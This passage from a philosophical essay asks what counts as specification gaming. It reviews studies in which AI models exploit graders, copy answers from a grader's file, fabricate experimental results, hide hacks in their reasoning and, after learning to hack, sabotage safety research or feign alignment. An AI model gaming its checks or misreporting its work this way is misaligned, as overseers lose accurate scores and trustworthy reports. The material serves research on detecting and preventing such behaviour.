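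An auditor therefore has to exclude some completions, and may be able to do so by finding out what the list is for. If people are going to read it, a look-alike symbol is as bad as the real one. If it goes into software that breaks on the character "#", the fourth completion is sensible. But if the auditor excludes that completion because it would let the model dodge the instruction, the auditor has already decided that the look-alike is a dodge, which is the inferential circularity that the approval test was supposed to avoid. The cinema case requires the same judgement, because someone has to decide whether it is reasonable to count a preference that the system produced.

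One could leave this judgement to a panel. He et al. used a panel of "reasonable interpreters", made up of language models, to judge whether 5,000 real scenarios complied with written principles. They measured the panel's disagreement by entropy, which is zero when the panel is unanimous and highest when it splits evenly. Rewriting ambiguous rules reduced the disagreement, as did telling the panel how to interpret them. Such a panel is a practical way to find undecided cases. But someone has to choose its members, and models with similar training may agree on a reading that the designers would find absurd. A rewritten rule that everyone reads alike may also differ from the one its authors intended.

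### Broad and narrow definitions

The choice of completion also affects published measurements. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with users' delusional beliefs, but only when the users' past conversations showed that they trusted AI uncritically. They trained some copies of the model by reinforcement learning. They left others unchanged and had another model rewrite their instructions to raise the reward. They then measured how often the model's written reasoning or its instructions stated the strategy in cases where it had agreed with a trusting user's delusion.

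Stating the exploit had two sensible definitions. The narrow one required the text to describe both parts of the exploit, sorting users by how trusting they were and then treating them differently. The broad one also counted any plan to agree with users for reasons unrelated to whether their beliefs were true. Switching from the broad definition to the narrow one lowered the detection rate significantly for the trained models' reasoning and modestly for the rewritten instructions. The models' behaviour was the same under both definitions.

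Biddulph and Carroll used the broad definition for their main results because their measure of the behaviour itself also counted any flattery of a trusting user, whatever the strategy behind it. That is a good reason, but someone asking whether a monitor would uncover the two-part exploit could reasonably prefer the narrow figure. Under the three-valued rule, texts that meet only the broad definition would be undecided, and a careful report would give both rates. For example, if 12 of 100 texts met the narrow definition and another 18 met only the broad one, the rate would be between 12 and 30 percent.

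Even with fixed definitions, judges disagreed about borderline texts. When Biddulph and Carroll replaced GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the two judges labeled 35 of 91 samples of reasoning from the flattery task differently. In 28 of the 35, one judge found no hack and the other found one that met only the broad definition. The researchers estimate that, for the trained models that hacked most often, the new judge would have raised the detection rate from 45 percent to about 75 percent. They also let judges and human annotators answer "unclear" but counted that answer as no hack, so the totals don't show those cases as undecided. Each annotator gave that answer for only 4 of 120 items.

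The researchers had made their definitions specific on purpose, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a strategy is reward hacking. They also tried a generic definition, which described hacking as exploiting a flaw in the evaluation rather than doing the task well. In this test, a model had to link words through common phrases and list reasons why each link might be invalid. It could score better by leaving out the criticism, which might persuade the grader that a link was bad. Another model then edited the instructions to remove any hacking. The editing cut the hacking rate from about 47 percent to about 25 percent with a specific description of the exploit, but only to about 43 percent with the generic definition. The editing model had left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". Biddulph and Carroll think the problem would have been clearer if the editing model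 had been told that every user had asked for criticism.

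## Judging exploits in environments built to be exploited

Some designers want models to exploit their environments. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems and planted 26 kinds of exploit in the programs that grade them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* explains that the researchers wanted to watch models learn to cheat so that they could test ways of noticing and preventing it. But the first models they trained learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits.

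A red-team environment is a task that designers build with known flaws, or run to find flaws, because they want to see exploits. Under the approval test, a behaviour is gaming only if the designers would reject it. If EleutherAI was hoping for exploits, then no exploit of its problems is gaming. The test therefore has the strange result that an environment built to study gaming could never contain any.

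How serious this problem is depends on what the designers tell the system. Some tell it to look for exploits, while others want exploits only within stated limits. Others give it an ordinary task and don't mention the shortcuts they have planted.

### Telling the system to hack

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested how many tasks an AI agent could pass without doing them. They collected 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work through a computer's command line and a script checks the result. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to find a way to pass each check without solving the task. The models could not read the checking script.

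The models passed the check in 4,848 runs. Some of these were honest solutions, so another language model judged each run and classed 3,632, or 75 percent, as hacks. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16 percent of the total. The researchers examined the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found no false alarms. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes, and some agents produced only the report that the script checked for, without setting up a working display.

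To repair the scripts, Zhong and colleagues had three agents take turns. A hacker tries to pass without solving the task. A fixer studies the successful attempt and either changes the script to block it or rules that it was a legitimate solution. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker can't find another exploit or ten rounds have passed.

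The repairs worked best on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast kernels like the ones Sakana's system wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked the original script in 76 percent of its attempts and the repaired script in none. All the KernelBench tasks the researchers used share one checking script, so a repair for one task protects the rest. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where the tests differ from task to task, the hacking success rate fell only from 39 to 17 percent.

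The solver is there to prevent the fixer from rejecting legitimate solutions. On KernelBench, the researchers replaced it with a ready-made solution to each task, which cost less to run. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of writing kernels along with the real exploits. The ready-made solutions didn't use that method, so they still passed and the mistake went undetected.

### Planting shortcuts and setting limits

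Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models realistic work such as searching logs and processing data. Thaman told them to complete the task with the tools provided and save the results, without mentioning exploits or monitoring. The models could solve the tasks honestly or take shortcuts, such as skipping a check or reading a file that revealed the answers.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log and list the entries that met certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps, but the model took two. It found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. Thaman scored the run as correct because the list was right, and also recorded an exploit.

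DeepSeek-R1-Zero took a shortcut in 13.9 percent of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. These counts come from automatic rules that mostly agreed with a manual check. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mainly on examples. Each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the two DeepSeek models appeared in all four kinds of task. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut exploit rates by 88 percent without making the models less successful.

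In 72 percent of the exploit runs, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale. R1-Zero once made up the results of a machine-learning experiment and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". That wording makes the shortcut sound like a sensible way to do the job, as a designer who approved of it would.

Researchers can measure a model's ability to hack by telling it to hack, and its inclination by leaving that instruction out. The two can differ a lot. EleutherAI trained four models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked for exploits, two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35 percent of the new ones. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

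Designers can also want some exploits and forbid others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models went beyond a hacking benchmark they had been assigned, and it calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

### Approving the data but not the solution

A defender of the approval test can reply, as with the algorithm developers who welcomed the Lego arm's flip, that designers may be glad something happened without accepting it as a solution. A teacher who leaves the answer key on a desk to see who copies from it may be pleased to catch someone, but won't pass the copied exam. If approval means only accepting the behavior as a solution, red-team environments can still contain gaming.

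This works well for most planted shortcuts. Thaman wanted to know how often models make up experimental results, so each case was useful data. But nobody who needed the experiment would accept invented results, and Thaman's scoring counts such runs as exploits.

The copied log entries are a harder case because the list was correct. A manager who needed only that list might be happy with it, but Thaman isn't, presumably because real logs don't come with a file of answers and a test should show whether the model can do the search. So the reply works only once we have settled what the task was. The model gamed the task if it was meant to show that it can search logs, but found a quick solution if all it had to do was produce this list. The written instructions asked for the list, so a model that took them at face value had some excuse.

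The reply also works when designers state limits on which exploits they accept. Suppose a company pays testers for each flaw they find in its login page, and one gets paid for copying a colleague's report. The company wanted flaws, but it doesn't accept this way of supplying them, so the tester gamed the scheme. A tester who breaks into the neighbouring company's offices and earns nothing by it has done something worse, but hasn't gamed anything, because gaming requires a high score. The answer is less clear when the limits are unclear. If the company never said whether its suppliers' websites were included, the designers haven't settled whether a tester may attack one.

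The reply fails when the instruction is to hack. Zhong and colleagues told their models to pass without solving the task, so a fake display is what they asked for. They approve of it both as data and as a way of carrying out the instruction, so none of the 3,632 hacks counts as gaming under the test.

The simplest approval test counts a run as gaming if it scores well and the designers didn't want it. That includes about 1,200 runs in which the model passed the check by doing the task properly, because the researchers discarded them. A defender of the test can answer that the instruction said not to solve the task, so an honest solution breaks the literal specification and is an ordinary failure. That seems right, but it is odd to need an argument that setting up a display properly isn't gaming.

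One solution is to ask whose specification the behaviour exploited, as with Volkswagen's software. The model was told to find an exploit, but other people wrote the benchmark tasks, and they wanted a working display. By their standards the fake is an exploit. An auditor can therefore say that the model gamed the benchmark but not the instruction it received. Zhong and colleagues seem to take a similar view, since they call a check hackable if an agent can earn full reward "without genuinely satisfying the instruction", meaning the benchmark's instruction.

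This solution works only if different people wrote the task and the request to hack it. Developers sometimes write both, often to control what a model learns from hacking.

### Permission during training

Developers who train models on programming tasks can't find every flaw in their graders, so some models will learn to exploit those flaws. The misbehaviour may then spread beyond programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with graders that could be fooled. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

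MacDiarmid and colleagues then added a passage to the training prompt that presented hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer led to broader misalignment. This was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

The technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it for a slightly different purpose, to stop models from learning the unwanted behaviour at all. They trained models on example answers, including programs that worked only on the supplied tests. They asked for such programs in the training prompts and removed the request afterwards. In four settings, the models picked up less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the skills the training was meant to teach. Requests that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training also gave better protection.

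The usual explanation is that a model told to hack only has to learn to follow the prompt. If it hacks without being told to, it may learn that it is the sort of system that cheats.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems. They made the tests wrong, so that correct programs failed and exploits were rewarded. They then ran three sets of misalignment tests, including one in which the model can frame a colleague to gain influence. Without inoculation, the models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment. Inoculated models also hacked, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

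The researchers also tried to convince a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They left the permission out of the later training prompts. The model came to speak well of hacking, defended it in debate and rated examples of its own hacks more favourably. But once it had learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models with no inoculation. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents, which were meant to break the link between hacking and misalignment, strengthened it. The model seemed to believe that hacking was approved of, but this belief didn't protect it the way a sentence in the prompt did.

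### Weaker results

Other tests of inoculation are less encouraging. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained a much smaller model, Olmo 7B, six times with different prompts. The model learned to hack every time, soonest when the prompt asked for hacking and latest when the prompt forbade it. On two of the misalignment tests, the inoculated versions did worst, the opposite of what MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

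This is weak evidence against inoculation. The researchers trained the model only once with each prompt. They also later found signs that one of their training settings had kept misalignment low in general, which left less for inoculation to prevent. A reader of Golechha and colleagues' post asked what to make of the result and was told that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to say much.

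Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more worrying problem. They inoculated models while training them on bad examples, such as insecure code and obvious lies. The models behaved well on standard questions but badly when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even when it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the researchers trained a model on its own answers or included written reasoning in the examples. Both changes make the experiment more like how companies train their models.

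Whether a prompt brings back the suppressed behaviour may depend more on how closely it resembles the inoculation prompt than on whether it permits the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour the closer the model's internal state is to its state under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording alone.

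### The same hack under five prompts

If permission changes what a model learns, prohibition may change it too. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small models on 1,461 hard programming problems with a grader that three known tricks could fool. Every prompt described the tricks. The researchers changed only what came next, using five versions modelled on those of MacDiarmid and colleagues:

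1. "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", because this helps to test the environment.
2. The only goal is to pass the grading script.
3. No comment on whether hacking is acceptable.
4. Hacks are undesirable, so solve the problems normally.
5. Hacks are undesirable, and only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would use them.

All four models learned to hack under all five prompts. The two prohibitions delayed the hacking and reduced it modestly. Hardly any of the programs solved the problems, so almost every pass was a hack.

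The prompts had a larger effect on what three of the models wrote in their reasoning. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the reasoning behind each hack openly described the hack, left it out, or presented it as legitimate. The table gives the percentage of hacks openly described.

| Model | Please hack | Just pass | No comment | Don't hack | Hacking is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
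| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 |

When the prompt permitted hacking, all four models nearly always described the hack openly. When the prompt said not to hack, the two Qwen models and Llama almost never described it openly, though Gemma usually still did. The smaller Qwen model often claimed that its trick was there to prevent reward hacking. It gave this false explanation mainly when asked about its own conduct, and still identified the trick as a hack when the researchers asked about it in general terms.

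In Hu and colleagues' study, the smaller Qwen model learned to hack openly under three of the prompts and to conceal its hacks under the two that prohibited hacking. A grader can therefore reward the same trick under every prompt while the model learns different behavior alongside it. A developer who forbids hacking without fixing the grader may get slightly fewer hacks but much less honest reasoning. Hu and colleagues didn't measure broader misalignment under each prompt, so their results don't show whether inoculation works.

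*Recontextualization*, another training method, uses both kinds of prompt. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the developer then trains it on those answers as if the prompt had allowed misbehaviour. The first prompt keeps hacks rare, and the second makes any hack that still occurs look like a response to a request. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that this prevented models from learning four kinds of gaming, including flattery and overwriting the code that tests their answers.

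### Does permission decide what counts as gaming?

These experiments may lend some support to the approval test. If permission can make a hack harmless to learn from, perhaps a permitted hack isn't gaming at all. Instructions are part of the specification, so a prompt that says "please hack" changes the task, and a model that fools the grader under that prompt has done what its designers asked.

But developers who inoculate a model usually don't want it to hack. They permit hacking to shape what the model learns, because they expect the grader to miss some hacks and want to limit the harm. If gaming depends on what the developers actually want, these hacks are still gaming. If it depends on the prompt's wording, developers can stop the same hacks from counting as gaming by adding a sentence, even though the code is just as broken.

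Recontextualization makes the second option hard to accept. Suppose a model hacks under a prompt that discourages hacking, and before training the developer replaces that prompt with one that allows it. The answer would count as gaming when the model wrote it but not when training began, even though nobody had edited the answer or come to approve of it more.

The wording of the prompts is also a problem for the approval test. Jose and Stastny used one containing the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." If approval stopped a behaviour from being reward hacking, this sentence would contradict itself, and no model could fulfil the request "please reward hack". A defender can reply that the prompts use "reward hacking" for behaviour that developers would normally reject. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that the designers' approval in this particular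 case no longer decides what counts as hacking.

Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter one, whatever the prompt had said. Had they used the approval test instead, the runs with the "please hack" prompt would have contained no hacks, and they couldn't have measured how much prohibiting hacks reduces them.

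## Replacing actual designers with idealized ones

Real designers misread videos, benefit from loopholes and leave questions undecided. The main attempt to fix the approval test is to ask what designers would say without these failings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take this approach when they define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood".

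This handles the raters who approved of the hovering claw, since they would have rejected the hover if they had understood what they were seeing. The definition is less clear about the shop owner whose pricing program learned to keep prices high, since the owner understands the program and wants the high prices. One could reply that the owner doesn't really understand why competition matters, but then "understand" means more than knowing the facts, and the definition needs to specify how much more.

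### Earlier ideal judges

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents around this kind of hypothetical verdict. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The hypothetical overseer has more time to think than the real one but the same aims. Christiano proposed this as a design for an agent rather than a definition of gaming, but an agent that predicted the ratings well would avoid whatever its overseer would reject after careful thought.

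Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, involves imagining much larger changes to people. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes only where they agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, someone who wants a diamond asks for the wrong one of two boxes, and would choose correctly if they knew which box held it. Becoming more like the person they wish to be is a bigger change, because it can alter what they want as well as how they try to get it.

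Both proposals resemble older theories of what is good for a person. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want the actual Lonnie to seek, in this case clear liquids.

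Railton's idealized person is an adviser, not a model to copy. *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026) retells an example the philosopher Michael Smith used to explain why this matters. Suppose you lose so badly at squash that you want to hit your opponent with your racket. A perfectly rational version of you would go over and shake hands. If you tried that in your actual state, you might hit your opponent, so the rational version would advise you to leave the court politely.

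Advice seems less useful for judging what an AI system did. Suppose a model writes a fast, correct kernel that its designers can't follow. Idealized designers who could follow it would use it. They might still advise the actual team to reject it, because the team couldn't repair it if something broke. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that the model gamed anything. The idealized designers' own verdict on the kernel is the relevant one.

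### Four grades of idealization

"If they understood" could stand for at least four sets of improvements, each of which includes the ones before it. A high-scoring behaviour is gaming if and only if the designers would not want it, given that:

1. informed designers know how the system got its score and what resulted, but keep their present aims, interests and inconsistencies;
2. reflective designers have also thought about the case until they have a settled view that is consistent with their other aims;
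3. impartial designers also give their own gains and losses no more weight than anyone else's;
4. wise designers are also right about what matters.

The table shows these grades for four cases from earlier sections. The team with no view is the one that never decided whether a model may list "Nike" from a hashtag. The red-team designers are researchers who told a model to pass a check without doing the task.

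| Case | Informed | Reflective | Impartial | Wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater fooled by the claw | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming |
| Firm that welcomes high prices | Not gaming | Not gaming | Gaming | Gaming, if the high prices are wrong |
| Team with no view | Undecided | Depends on how they reflect | Depends on how they reflect | Whatever the right answer is, if there is one |
| Red-team designers | Not gaming | Not gaming | Not gaming | Depends on what "right" covers |

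The rater needs only a second camera angle, but the firm already has the facts, and its owner could reflect for years and still prefer more money. Making the owner impartial would change the verdict, at least if the figures from Lee's simulated market are typical. When prices rise from competitive to monopoly levels, sellers gain about 0.76 × 1.05 − 0.98 × 0.33 = 0.47 per potential customer. The customers who still buy pay 0.72 more, which costs them 0.76 × 0.72 = 0.55 per potential customer, not counting the losses of those who stop buying. Customers therefore lose more than sellers gain, so someone who cared equally about both would not want the high prices.

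But an impartial owner would object just as much if the actual owner had told the program to charge the monopoly price and it had obeyed, even though the program would have exploited nothing. An impartial owner might also be delighted by a program that has plainly gamed its reward. For example, a shop's program that is rewarded for recorded sales could record sales at full price while giving the goods away to people who badly need them.

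A defender could ask impartial designers only whether the behaviour is an acceptable way of doing the task. The designers would say that giving the goods away isn't a way of making a profit, but they would also have to say that keeping prices high is one. Making the designers impartial therefore changes nothing if they are asked about the task, and it changes too much if they are asked whether the result is welcome.

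The team with no view already has the facts and is fair. It still has to choose a rule for hashtags, and there may be no right rule for its members to discover, however wise they become.

Idealization helps least with the red-team designers, because they have no failing to correct. Zhong and colleagues knew how the fake display worked, had thought carefully about it and weren't profiting at anyone's expense. They wanted the hack, and would still want it after any idealization that left them recognizably the same researchers.

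### Too little or too much

If we idealize the designers only a little, they keep their mistaken aims and their self-interest. Reflection might correct the imaginary GPT-4o team, which set out to help users and then came to want high ratings for their own sake. These two aims conflict, so a reflective team would have to resolve the conflict. But it could do so by giving up either aim, and if it gave up helpfulness, flattery would count as a success.

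If the designers are wise, their aims are no longer mistaken, but "right about what matters" has two possible meanings. It may mean that the designers have good aims in general. They would then be judging whether the behaviour was good, rather than whether it was specification gaming. Wise designers would also reject an honest stack that took all day, or a well-written advertisement for a dangerous product, though neither involves gaming.

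If idealized designers are those who are right about which high-scoring behaviours defeat the purpose of the task, nobody can predict their verdict without first working out whether the behaviour defeats the purpose. If a model copied log entries from a file of answers, for example, an auditor has to decide what the task was before saying whether these designers would reject the entries, and that is the question the auditor started with. "The designers would reject it" is then another way of saying "it is gaming", so the definition is inferentially circular, like the one that required designers to recognise gaming correctly.

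### Enoch's watch

A defender might settle for informed designers and accept the verdicts on the shop and the red team. But one can still ask why the designers need any improvement if their verdict makes a behaviour gaming. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, put this question to philosophers who think that people's responses determine what is valuable but count only the responses people would have in ideal conditions.

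Suppose you look at your watch to find out the time. You have a good reason to keep its batteries charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show the correct time. Now suppose your watch's reading determined the time. Whatever it showed would be right, even if it had stopped, so you would no longer have that reason to charge the batteries. Enoch concludes that only people who think a procedure tracks something independent of it have the natural reason to improve it.

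When the researchers who trained the claw added depth cues, they treated their raters' approval as a measurement that could be wrong. If that approval had made the hover a success, the researchers would have had nothing to fix. This is awkward for the approval test. The obvious reason for informing designers is to help them notice some feature of the behaviour, and that feature, rather than the designers' verdict, then seems to make the behaviour gaming.

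Enoch also considers the defence that idealized responses give the right answers where actual ones don't. He replies that many theories could be made to fit the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. This defence is weaker still for gaming, because even informed designers give an odd answer about the red team.

Another possible reason is that people already trust informed judgements more. Enoch thinks they do so because they believe there is something independent to get right. Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, recounts Enoch's example of theorists who don't believe in God but hold that an action is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. These theorists can't support their view by pointing out that believers already defer to prophets, because believers do so on the assumption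 that a prophet can detect what God requires, and the theorists reject that assumption. Similarly, people who ask Popov and colleagues about the Lego arm may do so because the researchers saw what it did, not because they think the researchers' answer makes it gaming.

Enoch grants that his argument from ordinary practice does not count against theorists who admit that they are revising the ordinary concept instead of describing it. This concession may help theorists of gaming more than theorists of value, because "specification gaming" is a recent technical term, and researchers are free to redefine it if they can show that the new definition sorts cases better.

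### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that we can have a good reason to idealize without assuming an independent right answer. For example, in a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best, the organisers have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. The organisers can do this without knowing which flavour will win or believing that one of them ought to win.

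The precautions help the taster judge accurately what each flavour is like, but the taster's liking still determines which one is their favourite. Sobel thinks idealized desires matter for the same reason. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Accurate information ensures that any desire she has to marry him is for the actual marriage.

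This fits the fooled raters very well, since a better view would let them respond to what the claw was really doing. The claw's position is the independent fact, and a defender can say that the raters' response to it settles whether the hover was gaming. So informing the designers doesn't commit anyone to treating them as mere detectors of gaming.

Sobel's reason doesn't support the other improvements nearly as well. The shop owner already approves of high prices as they really are. Making the owner impartial would change what the owner wants without giving a more accurate picture of the prices. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. Correcting what designers think they are approving and correcting what they care about are two such roles, and Sobel's argument justifies only the first.

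Sobel also limits the argument to well-being. People have a strong claim to the final say over which ice cream is best for them, since they are the ones who eat it. Designers have a similar claim over the purpose of a task, because they set it. Their informed wishes can settle whether they wanted a brick stacked or turned upside down. But a task can also affect other people, and the designers' wishes don't determine what is good for a shop's customers or for the users of a traffic system that changes people's preferences.

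The comparison fails completely for the team with no view. Cleansing the palate works because the taster's preferences stay much the same between spoonfuls, but the people who graded lists taken from tweets changed their standards as they read. Varying the order of the tweets might reveal this change, but not which of their standards to use.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejected Sobel's reply. Enoch had argued in his original paper that anyone who ties value to people's responses should start with the responses they actually have. For example, Railton wanted a person's good to suit that person, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as they are, not an imaginary adviser. He suspects that theorists turn to ideal responses only to avoid the wrong answers that actual responses give.

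Sobel thinks this misdescribes how people feel about information. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because the resulting desires might feel alien. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to the child's own tastes. Sobel seems right, which suggests a rough check on how far to idealize designers. They should be able to recognise the improved verdict as their own. Sakana AI evidently did, since it apologised and revised its results once it understood the exploit. By contrast, a shop owner who is told that an impartial person would cut prices can fairly reject that verdict, because the shop isn't run by an impartial person.

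### Practical problems and colours

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen agrees that Sobel's reply can't be extended to moral or aesthetic value, and gives a different reason to idealize: acting on uncorrected feelings gets people into trouble. If everyone praises and blames from their own position, they quarrel, so they learn to judge as an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator would. If they choose art and decoration on a whim, they get bored or end up with garish wallpaper, so they do better to defer to experienced, unprejudiced critics. People don't have to assume that there are independent facts about value to see that these ways of judging avoid quarrels and boredom.

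Unlike Sobel's argument, this one can justify making designers impartial, but it produces a different ideal judge for each practical problem. Kauppinen imagines an entertainer who is aesthetically admirable because she dresses brilliantly, but not morally admirable because she is mean to her assistants. Similarly, an ideal engineer could consider a pricing program a success while an impartial spectator finds it unacceptable. To decide which of them should judge gaming, we have to say what problem the word "gaming" is meant to solve. If the problem is that high scores mislead people about whether a system has done its task, the judge needs good information and a clear idea of the task's purpose. Impartiality between shops and customers doesn't help with that, and the judge need not be one of the designers.

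Kauppinen also distinguishes endorsing an attitude from approving of someone's having it. Suppose that admiring Kim Jong-un would save a hundred dissidents. An impartial spectator would approve of the admiration but wouldn't want anyone to succeed in acting like him, which is what admiration moves people to do. Similarly, the red-team designers are glad that a model faked the display in their experiment, but they wouldn't want models to fake displays for people who need working ones.

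We could therefore call a behaviour gaming if idealized designers wouldn't want it in cases where somebody relied on the result. That gives the natural verdict on the fake display, but we reach it by considering what a working display is for. The test no longer depends on the approval of the actual designers, who asked for the hack.

Jurjako's 2024 defence compares reasons for action to colours. Suppose, as some scientists and philosophers believe, that a thing is blue because of how it looks to normal observers in normal light. A person who sees a car under an orange lamp and is inclined to call it blue should still wait for better light before deciding, even though observers' responses give the car its colour. If so, Enoch's contrast is too sharp. A procedure can track a fact that depends on people's responses, as long as the fact depends on their responses in the right conditions.

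On this view, idealization is mainly meant to allow for people being wrong about what they have reason to do. Jurjako uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a man orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol. The man thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he is mistaken, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was. Similarly, appealing to what informed designers would approve of allows for mistakes by the actual designers.

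The colour analogy is less helpful beyond that. Jurjako acknowledges that people's reasons vary much more than their colour vision. Daylight is also an obvious standard for judging colours, but there is no agreed equivalent for judging an AI system's behaviour. A designer might reflect for an afternoon or a decade, alone or with colleagues, and the idea of reflection does not determine which of these is normal.

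The philosopher Voin Milevski has objected that accounts like Jurjako's are circular. If a correct judgement is just one that a rational person would endorse in ideal conditions, there may be no independent standard separating correct judgements from incorrect ones. Jurjako answers that this confuses what makes something a reason with how people find out that it is one. Grass may be green because of how it looks to ordinary people, but there are still sensible ways to check whether it is green.

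The answer is a fair defence of a theory about what reasons are, but an auditor who is unsure whether a recording shows specification gaming needs a way to find out. If the definition refers to informed designers, the auditor can gather the facts and show them to the actual team. If it refers to wise designers, the auditor can only work out the right verdict and assume that wise designers would agree.

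### Whether there is one idealized verdict

All of this assumes that idealized designers would reach a verdict. Several philosophers have doubted that a person could be fully informed even about the options in their own life. Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare all your possible first kisses, you would need to know what each would be like. But once you had experienced some of them, you could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. Forgetting each kiss before the next would solve that problem, but you would then have to remember them all at once to compare them. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that taking in so much information could change someone's personality, and it would then be unclear why the original person should care what the informed one wanted.

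These objections have little force in most cases of gaming. To judge a kernel, a designer needs to know whether it does the whole calculation, but doesn't need experience of every possible kernel. Sobel notes that even among philosophers who idealize, Williams asked only that people avoid false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately. A similarly modest standard would require designers to know how the system got its score and what it left undone.

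The objections matter more when a task's purpose concerns what people experience. Suppose designers want an assistant that is good for people over many years. To compare a flattering assistant with a blunt one, they might need to know what it is like to grow used to each, but getting used to flattery could change how bluntness feels.

Even if idealized designers would reach a verdict, different ways of idealizing them might produce different verdicts. In a 2021 essay, *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealize a person, that they may lead to different values, and that nothing obvious makes one of them authoritative. Letting the actual person choose the method doesn't fully solve the problem, because that person chooses without the improvements that idealization would bring. Carlsmith thinks that imagining idealized selves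 can help people decide what to value but can't fully settle the question for them.

This could happen with the hashtag team. Suppose two identical copies of the team have the same facts and plenty of time. One starts with tweets from a marketing campaign, where the names in hashtags are the main point, and decides that the model should list them. The other starts with tweets by amateur runners, where the brand names are decoration, and decides that it shouldn't. Each copy then reads the other set of tweets and finds a way to fit them into its rule. Both are informed, reflective and sincere, but they disagree about whether listing Nike is acceptable.

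One could require that all reasonable idealizations of the designer agree. Coherent extrapolated volition similarly acts only on wishes that converge, and Kauppinen counts someone as morally admirable only if any impartial spectator would endorse admiring them. Applied to gaming, this requirement gives the three-valued rule for designers with incomplete wishes, but with reasonable idealizations instead of reasonable completions. The claw's hover is still gaming and the Nike answer is still undecided. Someone also still has to say which idealizations are reasonable.

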